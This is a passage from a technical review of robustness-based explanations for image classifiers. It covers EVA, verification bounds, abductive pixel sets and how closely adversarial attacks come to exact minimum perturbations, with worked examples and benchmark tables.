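The other fault is that a large difference in brightness need not mean great importance. Bone is very bright in a CT scan, so removing it produces a large difference even if the classifier pays it only slight attention. Charachon and colleagues therefore follow a straight path from x_s to x_a and compute the classifier's gradient at 50 points along it. The importance of a pixel is

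(x_a − x_s)² × the average size of the gradient at that pixel.

Suppose one pixel changes by 0.6 with an average gradient of 0.1, and another changes by 0.3 with an average gradient of 1. The first pixel ranks higher by plain difference, but the second ranks higher in the weighted map, where their values are 0.036 and 0.09. Charachon and colleagues also smooth the map in the final version.

They kept the top 10% of pixels in each map for pneumonia and the top 2% for tumours, then compared the resulting regions with those that experts had marked. The score is the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

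| Importance map | Pneumonia | Brain tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.238 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 0.204 | 0.290 |
| Difference from the original scan | 0.221 | 0.322 |
| The same, weighted and smoothed | 0.321 | 0.428 |
| Difference from the generated image x_s | 0.299 | 0.411 |
| The same, weighted and smoothed | 0.335 | 0.432 |

Each correction helps by itself, but using both helps only slightly more, probably because they suppress the same reconstruction errors. Agreement with experts shows that a map finds the disease, which is a good sign if the classifier is accurate but doesn't prove that the map ranks regions as the classifier does. Charachon and colleagues therefore also altered the scans region by region, in the order of importance given by the map, and measured the classifier's response. They used a separate generative model to make these changes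 because replacing regions with zeros or noise had failed for every explanation method they tested. On a combined score where higher is better, weighting and smoothing raised the result for the second kind of map from 0.593 to 0.712 for pneumonia and from 0.754 to 0.788 for tumours.

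## The case for exhaustive checking

The methods described so far draw conclusions from testing only some of the possible changes. A successful attack proves that a small change can alter the decision, but a failed attack proves nothing, because it may have missed a change that works. Fel and colleagues object to attack-based explanations because a failed attack therefore gives no reliable importance score. Testing every change is impossible. By their count, LIME would need more than 10¹⁹ altered images to cover every combination of just 64 image segments.

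Verification calculates limits on the classifier's output that hold for every perturbation in a set. It complements attacks, because an attack that changes the decision gives an upper bound on Robustness-S, and a proof that no perturbation of size up to ε can change it gives a lower bound. Fel and colleagues use these limits in a method called EVA to compute an importance map. Other researchers use them to find sets of pixels that provably determine the decision.

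### Bounding the output of a small network

The simplest technique is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single image. Take an image of two pixels, both with brightness 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let each change by up to 0.5. The network has two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Its output is the margin m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.7, the score of the predicted class minus that of its only rival. The original image has a margin of 1.7, and the decision stands as long as the margin stays positive. The calculation has three steps:

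1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The margin is therefore at least 0 − 1 + 0.7 = −0.3 and at most 2 − 0 + 0.7 = 2.7.

The lower limit is negative, so this calculation can't rule out a changed decision. But no image has a margin of −0.3, because that would require h₁ to be 0, which happens only when both pixels are black, and h₂ to be 1, which happens only when pixel 1 is white. The calculation doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same pixels.

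Linear relaxation keeps track of this by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the pixels. The input to h₁ is never negative, so h₁ equals x₁ + x₂. The input z to h₂ runs from l = −1 to u = 1, and over that range the ReLU never rises above the straight line between its end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) = 0.5z + 0.5.

Substituting this into the margin gives

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.2.

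The right-hand side is smallest when both pixels are black, where it equals 0.2. This proves that no allowed perturbation changes the decision.

The true minimum is 0.7. A verifier can find it by treating the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ separately, because the network is linear in each. The margin is 2x₂ + 0.7 in one case and x₁ + x₂ + 0.7 in the other, and neither falls below 0.7. Verifiers that aim for exact answers split the problem this way, a strategy called branch and bound, so they face the exponential growth in cases described earlier.

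The error grows as the bounds pass through more layers. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example with two layers of two neurons each. The network's true output range is −33 to about 18.9. Interval propagation gives −56 to 32, and CROWN, a linear relaxation that works backwards from the output, gives −42 to 24.3.

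### How EVA scores a region

EVA starts from a quantity that Fel and colleagues call adversarial overlap. Let c be the predicted class and B the set of allowed perturbations. The overlap is the largest lead that any other class can gain:

AO(B) = the maximum of f_c′(x + δ) − f_c(x + δ) over all δ in B and all classes c′ other than c.

If the overlap is positive, some allowed perturbation changes the decision. Its exact value is usually out of reach, so EVA uses an upper bound U(B) from verification. It then freezes a region u, meaning that the pixels in u must keep their original values, and computes the bound again for the remaining perturbations B_u. The importance of the region is the drop:

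EVA(u) = U(B) − U(B_u).

In their experiments, Fel and colleagues divided each image into a 12 × 12 grid. One explanation therefore needs 145 bounds, one with every cell free and one for each frozen cell. The program can compute these bounds in parallel, whereas Greedy-AS needs tens of thousands of attacks, run in successive rounds.

In the two-pixel example, the overlap is the smallest margin with its sign reversed. The table compares the exact values with the two kinds of bound.

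| | Exact | Linear relaxation | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, both pixels free | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Overlap, pixel 1 frozen | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Overlap, pixel 2 frozen | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Importance of pixel 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Importance of pixel 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The exact calculation gives pixel 1 no importance, because the margin can fall to 0.7 whether or not pixel 1 changes. Linear relaxation overstates both pixels' scores but ranks them correctly. Interval propagation gives both pixels the same score.

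The example bounds the margin directly. EVA instead bounds each class score separately and subtracts the lower limit for the predicted class from the highest upper limit among the others. These two limits may come from different perturbations, which loosens the bound further. Marzari and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to add a layer that computes the margin inside the network.

EVA can also explain why an image does not belong to a given class, by considering only that class's lead. For handwritten digits, Fel and colleagues compute one map for perturbations that only brighten pixels and another for those that only darken them, then subtract one map from the other. The result shows where adding a stroke would increase the target class's lead and where removing one would.

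### What the guarantee covers

Each bound in EVA covers every allowed perturbation, but the importance score is the difference between two upper bounds, U(B) − U(B_u). Any excess in U(B) raises the score and any excess in U(B_u) lowers it, so the score can be higher or lower than the true drop.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true overlap is 2 with all regions free, and the verifier's bound is 4.

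| | True overlap | Bound | True importance | EVA's importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions free | 2.0 | 4.0 | | |
| Region u frozen | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Region v frozen | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

All three bounds are valid, yet EVA ranks v far above u when the opposite is true. The ranking depends only on the bounds for the frozen regions, because the bound for the free image is the same for every region, and a verifier's bounds may be much looser for one frozen region than for another.

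Fel and colleagues prove in Theorem C.6 that EVA finds the best possible relevant set under certain conditions. If exactly one decision-changing perturbation is closest to the image, EVA ranks the pixels that perturbation alters above all others. If there are k such pixels, EVA's relevant set has the lowest possible Robustness-S_r once it contains at least k pixels.

The proof uses the exact overlap, so it doesn't apply to the bounds that EVA computes in practice. It also requires a radius equal to the size of the closest perturbation, but the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used a fixed radius of 0.5.

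Even with exact values, the theorem is of little use when the closest perturbation alters every pixel, as is usual under the L-infinity norm that Fel and colleagues used. For the earlier linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 12x₃, with a margin of 26, the closest perturbation lowers all three pixels by 26/19, or 1.37. The theorem then guarantees only that the set of all three pixels is the best set of three. If one weight were zero, changing that pixel would not affect the result, so the closest perturbation would not be unique and the theorem would not apply. Under the L1 norm, the closest perturbation alters only pixel 3, and the theorem correctly ranks that pixel first.

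The uniqueness condition also excludes a case in which EVA fails even with exact values. In the earlier example, the classifier reports a dog only if two pixels are both bright, so darkening either one changes the decision. Freezing one leaves the other free to change, so the overlap doesn't drop, and EVA gives both pixels an importance of zero.

Fel and colleagues also prove a stability theorem. If no class score can change by more than L times the distance between two images, then moving the image by up to r changes EVA's score for a region by at most 4L(ε + r). But under the same assumption, exact scores always lie between 0 and 2Lε, so no two can differ by more than 2Lε, even for unrelated images. This bound is already tighter than the theorem's, so the theorem adds nothing.

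For ImageNet, Fel and colleagues acknowledge that they give up the guarantee. Verifying all of VGG16, a large photograph classifier, was too slow, so they applied random perturbations and recorded the lowest and highest value of each of the 4,096 neurons in the penultimate layer. They then verified only the part of the network from that layer to the output. The sampled ranges are narrower than the true ones, so the final limits may exclude outputs that the network can produce.

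Ranges estimated from random samples may be much too narrow. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 pixels, each of which can change by up to ε, so the sum can change by up to 10,000ε. Random changes mostly cancel out, and their sum has a standard deviation of only about 58ε. Even a sample four standard deviations from the mean reaches only about 2% of the maximum change.

Marzari and colleagues show that sampled ranges can still support a statistical guarantee. With probability 1 − Rⁿ, the highest of n random values is at least as high as a fraction R of all possible values. About 4,600 samples are enough for 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of random perturbations exceed the recorded maximum. This helps estimate how often a network fails under random noise, but it doesn't rule out the rare perturbations that an attacker searches for.

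### Tighter bounds and plain sampling

To test whether better bounds give better explanations, Fel and colleagues ran EVA on MNIST with several verification methods. The fidelity score in the table is the correlation between the total importance the map gives to a set of pixels and the fall in the class score when those pixels are replaced with random values. Each set is chosen at random and covers 20% of the image. "Forward" is a linear relaxation that works from the input to the output, and "backward" is CROWN.

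| Verification method | Average bound on overlap (lower is tighter) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Fidelity (higher is better) | Robustness-S_r (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4.58 | 0.148 | 0.588 | 0.222 | 0.077 |
| Forward | 2.66 | 0.150 | 0.580 | 0.209 | 0.078 |
| Backward | 2.36 | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.274 | 0.074 |
| All three combined | 1.55 | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |

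Fel and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds give better scores. The combined method's results support this, since it has the tightest bounds and leads on every score. But the forward method does slightly worse than interval propagation on all four scores, despite having much tighter bounds. This is probably because the tightness column shows the bound with all pixels free. Changing that bound adds the same amount to every region's importance, which affects neither the ranking nor the fidelity score, since the latter is a correlation. The tightness of the frozen bounds would be more informative.

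Fel and colleagues also replaced the verified bounds with the largest overlap found among randomly sampled perturbations. Their Greedy-AO variant selects step by step, as Greedy-AS does, but uses the overlap found by an attack instead of the distance.

| Data set and method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Fidelity (higher is better) | Robustness-S_r (lower is better) |
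|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |
| MNIST, sampling | 0.101 | 0.621 | 0.378 | 0.067 |
| MNIST, Greedy-AO | 0.237 | 0.572 | 0.244 | 0.063 |
| CIFAR-10, EVA | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.352 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-10, sampling | 0.184 | 0.270 | 0.397 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-10, Greedy-AO | 0.162 | 0.283 | 0.041 | 0.024 |

Sampling comes close to EVA on most scores, even though sampling underestimates the overlap and verification overestimates it. Sampling beats EVA on Robustness-S_r for both data sets and on fidelity for CIFAR-10, where EVA ran without the backward method. Much of EVA's success therefore seems to come from freezing one region at a time, which both versions do, rather than from exhaustive checking. Verification is clearly better on insertion for MNIST, and it is 11 times faster than sampling on MNIST and 15 times faster on CIFAR-10.

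### Sets of pixels that fix the decision

Verification can also be used without subtracting bounds, which keeps the guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, looked for abductive explanations, which are sets of input features whose values determine the model's decision whatever values the other features take. For images, later researchers usually let the other pixels change only within a radius ε. In the terms used earlier, a set of pixels is then an abductive explanation if the robustness of its complement is provably greater than ε.

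One of EVA's bounds can supply such a proof. If U(B_u) is zero or less, no allowed perturbation changes the decision while region u is frozen, so u is an abductive explanation. But EVA uses the bounds only to rank regions and doesn't look for a set with this property. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) write that hybrid methods such as EVA often lose the mathematical properties of a formal explanation. Melanie Ducoffe co-wrote *FAME* and also helped to develop EVA.

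The set of all pixels is always an abductive explanation, so the aim is to find a small one. The standard procedure removes pixels one at a time:

1. Fix every pixel at its original value.
2. Free one more pixel, and ask a verifier whether any change to the freed pixels within the radius can alter the decision.
3. If the verifier proves that none can, leave the pixel free. Otherwise, fix it again for good.
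4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel has had its turn. The pixels that are still fixed form the explanation.

If the verifier always gives a definite answer, the resulting set is minimal, meaning that removing any pixel from it would break the guarantee, but it may not be the smallest such set. Suppose a classifier reports a dog if pixel 1 is bright, or if pixels 2 and 3 are both bright, and all three are bright in the image. If the procedure tests pixel 1 first, it can free that pixel because pixels 2 and 3 are enough, but it must then keep both of them. If it tests pixel 1 last, it keeps only pixel 1.

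The order of testing therefore matters, but choosing a good order requires some idea of which pixels are important, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Finding a set that is guaranteed to be the smallest is much harder. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that, for neural networks in general, this can take exponentially many calls to a verifier, each solving an NP-hard problem.

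### How far the proofs scale

*VeriX* (2022) applied the one-pixel-at-a-time procedure to image classifiers. It calls the verifier once for each pixel, so its running time grows with the size of the image. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) showed this growth with digits resized from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels. The successor, VeriX+, from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), tests pixels in batches and splits a batch in two only if the verifier can't free it all at once.

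Boumazouza and colleagues free many pixels together without relying on a fixed order. Testing each pixel separately is not enough, because two pixels that are harmless alone may change the decision together. Linear relaxation solves this by bounding how much each pixel could add to a rival class's lead. A batch is safe to free if the sum of its pixels' bounds stays within the available margin for every rival.

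In their example, the margins are 10 for one rival and 20 for the other. Freeing pixel 1 uses up 2 of the first margin and 8 of the second, pixel 2 uses up 7 and 4, and pixel 3 uses up 3 and 3. The program first frees pixel 3, which uses at most 30% of either margin, and then pixel 1. Adding pixel 2 would bring the total for the first rival to 12, which exceeds the margin of 10, so pixel 2 stays fixed. After each batch, the program limits how many of the remaining pixels may vary together, which tightens the bounds, and tries again.

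Repeating the calculation is essential for deeper networks. On a small residual network for CIFAR-10, a single round freed about 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, and repeated rounds freed 476. VeriX+ with an exact verifier ran out of time or memory on the same network. For smaller networks, Boumazouza and colleagues report that their method consistently gives smaller explanations than VeriX+ alone, but on one traffic-sign network the average explanation grew from 313 to 333 features, while the time fell from 56 to 9 seconds.

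When the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, the standard procedure keeps that pixel fixed and so treats it as important, even though it may not be. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, instead label the pixel "unknown" and leave it free in later tests. Those tests then cover more changes, which makes it easier to find one that alters the decision.

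They tried both versions on a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 ReLU neurons. The standard explanation took more than seven hours per image to compute and contained 731 pixels on average, all included only because the verifier had timed out. The new version took less than two hours. It found decision-changing perturbations for 467 pixels and left 266 unknown. These are averages over only three images.

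The division also depends on the order of testing, because a pixel's label partly reflects which other pixels were free when it was tested. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, two orders gave explanations of almost the same size, 462 and 469 pixels, but 210 pixels had a known decision-changing perturbation in one and 262 in the other.

The table gives the average results of the newer methods. The teams used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. The pixel counts for De Palma and colleagues include the unknown pixels.

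| Network | Largest change allowed per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network (Boumazouza and colleagues, finished with VeriX+) | 0.05 | 114 of 784 | 34 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 residual network (Boumazouza and colleagues) | 2/255 | 548 of 1,024 | 32 minutes |
| Seven-layer MNIST network (De Palma and colleagues) | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
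| Seven-layer CIFAR-10 network (De Palma and colleagues) | 16/255 | 733 | 109 minutes |

A reader learns little about what mattered from an explanation that contains more than half of the image. The guarantee for the residual network is also modest, because it only says that the decision stays the same if 548 pixels keep their exact values and the other 476 change by less than 1% of the brightness range. Both CIFAR-10 networks had also been trained to resist small perturbations, which makes a proof easier to obtain. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has had no such training and takes about 50 times as many pixels as input.

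Larger radii would make the guarantee more interesting, but they also allow more adversarial noise. The verifier must check every array of pixels within the radius, including many that no camera would produce, so anyone who accepts the argument for realistic changes will think that such proofs cover the wrong images. Sometimes the result is still easy to interpret. De Palma and colleagues show a handwritten digit where the pixels known to have decision-changing perturbations suggest how to turn it into another digit.

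### Models built for easier proofs

Another approach is to choose a model that makes proofs easier. A neural additive model computes a separate function of each input feature and adds up the results. Because the features don't interact, the number of verifier calls needed to find the smallest sufficient set grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Refaeli and colleagues proved that this advantage can disappear when features interact. Even if each function depends on only a small, fixed number of features, finding the smallest set is as hard as it is for neural networks in general.

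They also found two ways around this. One is to require a stronger guarantee, under which the decision must hold even if a free feature takes different values in different functions. Suppose a model adds two functions that both depend on a free feature. They give −2 and 3 when the feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The sum is 1 either way, so the decision is safe. Under the stronger requirement, the feature can be 0 in the first function and 1 in the second, which gives −4. The interval calculation for the two-neuron network had the same weakness. The stronger requirement makes the search tractable, but the explanation may include features that an ordinary guarantee would leave free. It gave the smallest average explanations on only four of nine tabular data sets.

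The other way is to limit which features interact, so that they fall into small, separate groups. The search then finds the smallest ordinary explanation. On all nine data sets, its explanations were smaller on average than those found by removing features one at a time. For a set of credit records, it kept 31% of the features, while two versions of the one-at-a-time procedure kept 55% and 66%.

Image classifiers rarely have this structure. If pixel 1 interacts with pixel 2, and pixel 2 with pixel 3, all three belong to the same group. A convolutional network combines overlapping patches of neighbouring pixels, so this chain soon links the whole image into one group.

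### From the mathematical network to the deployed one

A verifier usually analyses a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. In standard double precision, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, while subtracting before adding gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that correct bounds for the mathematical network need not hold for the deployed one. The order of operations can vary with the hardware, the software and even the number of images processed together, so a proof about a deployed classifier would have to account for these details.

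## How close do the searches come to the smallest change?

Verification is too slow for most photograph classifiers, so the distance used in an explanation usually comes from an attack or a generative model. If such a search succeeds, it gives an upper bound on the true distance; a failed search provides no information about that distance. More computing time can lower the bound, but it can't show how far the bound still is from the minimum.

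A search limited to images that a generative model can produce may also miss the smallest change, because the closest image that changes the decision may not be among them. This restriction can make the smallest available change larger but never smaller.

### How errors reach the explanation

Suppose two sets of pixels, A and B, have true distances of 1.0 and 1.2, and an attack finds perturbations of size 1.5 for A and 1.25 for B. Lower is better on Robustness-S_r, so A should rank above B. The attack's results are both valid upper bounds, but they rank B above A.

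An attack can overestimate the minimum distance but never underestimate it, so a weak attack inflates both robustness criteria. This makes an explanation look worse on Robustness-S_r, where lower is better, and better on the robustness of the complement, where higher is better.

The problem gets worse when the explanation method uses the attack's estimates to choose the pixels. Hsieh and colleagues describe choosing a set with low Robustness-S_r as a cooperative game, because the explanation method and the attack both search for a small perturbation. Maximising the robustness of the complement is an adversarial game, in which the explanation method tries to make the smallest successful perturbation as large as possible. It can do this by finding pixels that matter, or by finding a set on which the attack happens to fail.

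Imagine 100 candidate sets whose complements all have a true distance of 2.0. The attack returns 2.1 for 99 of them but gets stuck on the last and returns 3.0. An explainer that maximises the estimate will choose the last set and give it a score of 3.0, although it is no better than the others. An explainer that minimises the estimate would avoid such a set, but it may overlook a good set on which the attack got stuck.

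On ImageNet, Greedy-AS was clearly ahead on the robustness of the complement but only tied with the plain gradient on Robustness-S_r. An explainer that exploited failed attacks would produce this pattern, but so would one that was better at finding sufficient pixels. Measuring the same sets again with a different attack would help distinguish these two explanations.

Some errors in the estimated distances do no harm. If an attack overestimated every distance by 10%, all the coefficients in Greedy-AS's regression would grow by 10% and their order would stay the same. Errors that vary at random from one set to the next partly cancel out over 5,000 subsets. Errors do harm when they depend on which pixels are in the set, for instance when including a certain pixel regularly leads the attack in a poor direction. The variation in the overestimates therefore matters as much as their average size.

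### Attacks compared with exact minima

On very small networks, a verifier can find the true minimum. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained a handwritten-digit classifier with 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that disappears once the target class has the highest score. Starting from the attack's result, they used the Reluplex verifier and binary search to find the smallest distance to within 0.001.

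They took ten images and tried to change each into each of the nine other digits, which gives 90 tasks for every combination of network and norm. The table covers only the tasks that the verifier finished. The last column averages the percentages of the individual tasks, so it can't be calculated from the two average distances.

| Network and norm | Tasks finished | Attack's average distance | Average true minimum | Average reduction |
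|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues set aside the row with only six finished tasks and conclude that the attack often comes within about 7 to 13% of the minimum. These figures are averages, and in many cases the true minimum was 30 or 40% smaller than the attack's result. For a handwritten 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was between 21 and 47% smaller, depending on the target digit. Two targets that the attack reached at a distance of 0.20 could therefore have true distances of 0.158 and 0.106.

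These misses happened because the gradient at first led away from the nearest decision-changing image. When the researchers moved the starting point slightly towards the known minimum, gradient descent found it. Starting with random steps didn't help much. This makes it less reassuring that Mądry and colleagues' 100,000 restarts of PGD all reached similar losses, because they could all have missed the best perturbation.

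Marro and Lombardi (2023) made a much larger comparison in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, using more than 2,200 images and nine small networks for each of two data sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran seven attacks on every image and computed the exact L-infinity distance with the MIPVerify solver. The whole project took about 45,000 core-hours. The table shows how much the attacks overestimated the distance on average, with the thorough settings unless stated otherwise.

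| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| PGD, faster settings | 16.2% | 20.2% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Closest result of all seven attacks | 4.1% | 2.2% |

Taking the closest result from any attack for each image removes most of the error, because the attacks fail on different images. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which moves along the decision boundary towards the original image, performed very poorly on average on CIFAR-10. Yet leaving it out raised the combined error from 2.2% to 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.1% to 6.8% on MNIST. Running an attack for longer helped far less than combining different attacks. Increasing PGD from 200 steps to 5,000 on CIFAR-10 lowered its error by less than one percentage point.

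Hsieh and colleagues used only PGD, with 100 steps, and called its results "reasonably tight upper bounds". If the errors in the table applied to their networks, their distances would be 10 to 20% too large. The errors may differ, because Hsieh and colleagues used the L2 norm and, for ImageNet, a far larger network.

Marro and Lombardi note that an attack with a predictable error is almost as useful as an exact method, because one can correct for the error. In their experiments, a linear function of the combined attacks' distance predicted the true distance with an average R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. But that fit is across different images, whose distances vary widely. An importance map depends on comparing sets of pixels in the same image, and their distances may differ by only a few percent. Greedy-AS and the plain gradient, for example, differ by 3.5% on Robustness-S_r for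 ImageNet. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Marro and Lombardi confined the perturbations to part of the image, so their results don't show how much the error varies from one set of pixels to another.

Both studies are also biased towards cases that are easy to solve. Marro and Lombardi left out 12% of the MNIST results and 16% of the CIFAR-10 results (44% for one CIFAR-10 network) because the solver couldn't prove a minimum. Attacks may do worse on these cases. The CIFAR-10 networks were also poor classifiers, with accuracies between 32% and 56%.

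### The gap at a fixed radius

Another way to test an attack is to fix the radius and measure how far the attack can lower the margin. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) compared PGD with its own search on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

Their search represents each ReLU exactly by two non-negative numbers, p and q, at least one of which must be zero. The neuron's input is p − q and its output is p, so an input of 3 gives p = 3 and q = 0, while an input of −2 gives p = 0 and q = 2. A standard optimisation program can then adjust the image and all the neurons together. Every solution corresponds to a real image, so its margin is an upper bound on the smallest margin within the radius.

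| Radius | Images with a bound from PGD | PGD's average error | Images with a bound from E-Globe | E-Globe's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21% | 0.17 | 100% | 0.0005 |
| 0.03 | 42% | 0.204 | 100% | 0.003 |

The difference in accuracy is large, but PGD's low percentages are easy to misread because Li and colleagues counted PGD as returning no bound whenever it failed to change the decision. In some of these cases, PGD may have failed because no perturbation within the radius changes the decision. PGD could also have returned a bound for every image, because the margin of any perturbed image it tries is an upper bound even if the decision stays the same.

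PGD took 0.002 seconds on average, which suggests a very short run. Li and colleagues don't give the number of steps or restarts. E-Globe took up to about 30 seconds on problems of moderate size. An exact solver typically took 100 times as long as E-Globe on the harder problems, and many of its runs reached the 2,500-second limit.

These are errors in the margin, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages for distance. Converting them to errors in distance depends on how steeply the margin falls. For the earlier linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 12x₃, the margin falls by 13 for each unit of L2 distance, so an error of 0.2 in the margin would correspond to an error of 0.015 in the distance. On a flatter classifier, the same error could leave an attack far from the boundary.

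### Comparing attacks on large classifiers

Researchers cannot compute exact minima for large photograph classifiers, but they can compare attacks with one another. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the more promising implementations on four ImageNet classifiers. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. Hsieh and colleagues' search needs about that many passes for one distance if it tries ten radii with 100 steps each.

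For every attack, Cinà and colleagues plot the share of images that the classifier still gets right as the allowed perturbation grows. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner and leaves a smaller area A under it. They also construct a reference curve with area A*, using the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. The optimality score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

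where ρ is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the radius at which the reference curve reaches zero. An attack scores 1 if it matches the reference on every image, and 0 if it changes no decisions within ε₀.

Suppose two correctly classified images have smallest known distances of 1 and 2. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 2 and A* is 1.5. An attack that finds distances of 1.2 and 2 has an area of 1.6, so it scores (2 − 1.6)/(2 − 1.5) = 0.8. Its average distance is only 6.7% too large, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that the distances are 20% too large.

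The best attack depends on the norm. For L-infinity, a version of APGD that tries several target classes ranked first, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For L2, the norm in Hsieh and colleagues' experiments, DDN ranked first on both data sets, though it tied with APGD at 92.9% on CIFAR-10. DDN shrinks the perturbation whenever the current image already changes the decision and enlarges it otherwise. Plain PGD was not among the top five for L2 on either data set, although the basic iterative method, a close relative, came third on ImageNet.

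None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, but Hsieh and colleagues report a step size of 1.0, which they chose to get the tightest bound efficiently. Greedy-AS's area of 43.97 on ImageNet covers relevant sets from 5 to 45% of the pixels, a range of 40 percentage points, so its average distance is about 44/40, or 1.1. A single step is therefore almost as long as the average perturbation. Such long steps work well if the decision boundary is nearly flat, but if it curves, smaller steps towards the end of the search might find a closer point.

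The software matters as much as the choice of attack. With the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. The ART version restarted the attack five times instead of once at every radius, so it used up its passes before it could test the smaller radii. With the L2 norm on ImageNet, the original version scored 36.2%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues observed that these two versions used different loss functions. Two teams could therefore report using the same attack but get very different distances for the same explanation.

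The optimality score compares an attack with the best result among the tested attacks, so an attack can score high and still be far from the true minimum if all of them miss the same smaller perturbation. Almost all of them follow gradients, so they may well miss the same perturbations, as the digit experiments of Carlini and colleagues suggest. An attack's score can also fall later if a new attack finds smaller perturbations.

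### When gradients hide the boundary

In gradient masking, a classifier gives attacks no useful gradient even though a small change would alter its decision. For example, a classifier might first round every pixel to black or white. Brightening a pixel very slightly usually leaves the rounded image unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet if many pixels have a brightness of 0.51, lowering them to 0.49 turns them all from white to black, so the decision boundary may be very close even though PGD fails to find it.

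An explanation based on such failures would make the classifier appear highly robust to changes outside almost any set of pixels. The problem is common in classifiers modified to resist attacks. In 2018, Carlini and two other researchers showed that seven of the defences accepted at one conference that year were vulnerable to attack.

Adversarial training did better when Carlini and colleagues checked it against exact minima. On the 35 tasks that the verifier finished for both networks, it increased the average true distance from 0.039 to 0.165. So, at least for this small network, the training moved the boundary farther away on average and did not just make it harder to find. In seven of the 35 tasks, however, the distance became shorter.

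A simple test for masking is to remove the limit on the perturbation. An attack should then always succeed, because it could turn the picture into one of another class. Cinà and colleagues treat any failure at unlimited size as a sign that something is wrong with the attack. This test is less conclusive for explanations, because changing only a small set of pixels may not be enough to alter the decision. Another check is to use attacks that rely only on the classifier's decisions, not on gradients. Hsieh and colleagues suggest them for decision trees, which have no gradients.

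### Searches through a generative model

A generated counterfactual image can be farther from the original than necessary for two reasons. The generator may be unable to produce closer ones, and the search may have missed the closest one it can produce. In the earlier example with a corner pixel that never varies, the true minimum distance was 2, but no realistic counterfactual lay closer than 5.2. If a search found one at a distance of 6, the restriction to realistic images would account for 3.2 of the excess and the search for 0.8.

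None of the diffusion and latent-space methods described earlier has published errors against exact minima, and such errors may never have been measured. The available studies mostly compare these methods with one another. Researchers who study attacks, as in *Adversarial Frontiers*, look for the smallest distance, while many who use generators deliberately accept a longer one. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) proposes explanations that lie further from the decision boundary so that they better represent the real data.

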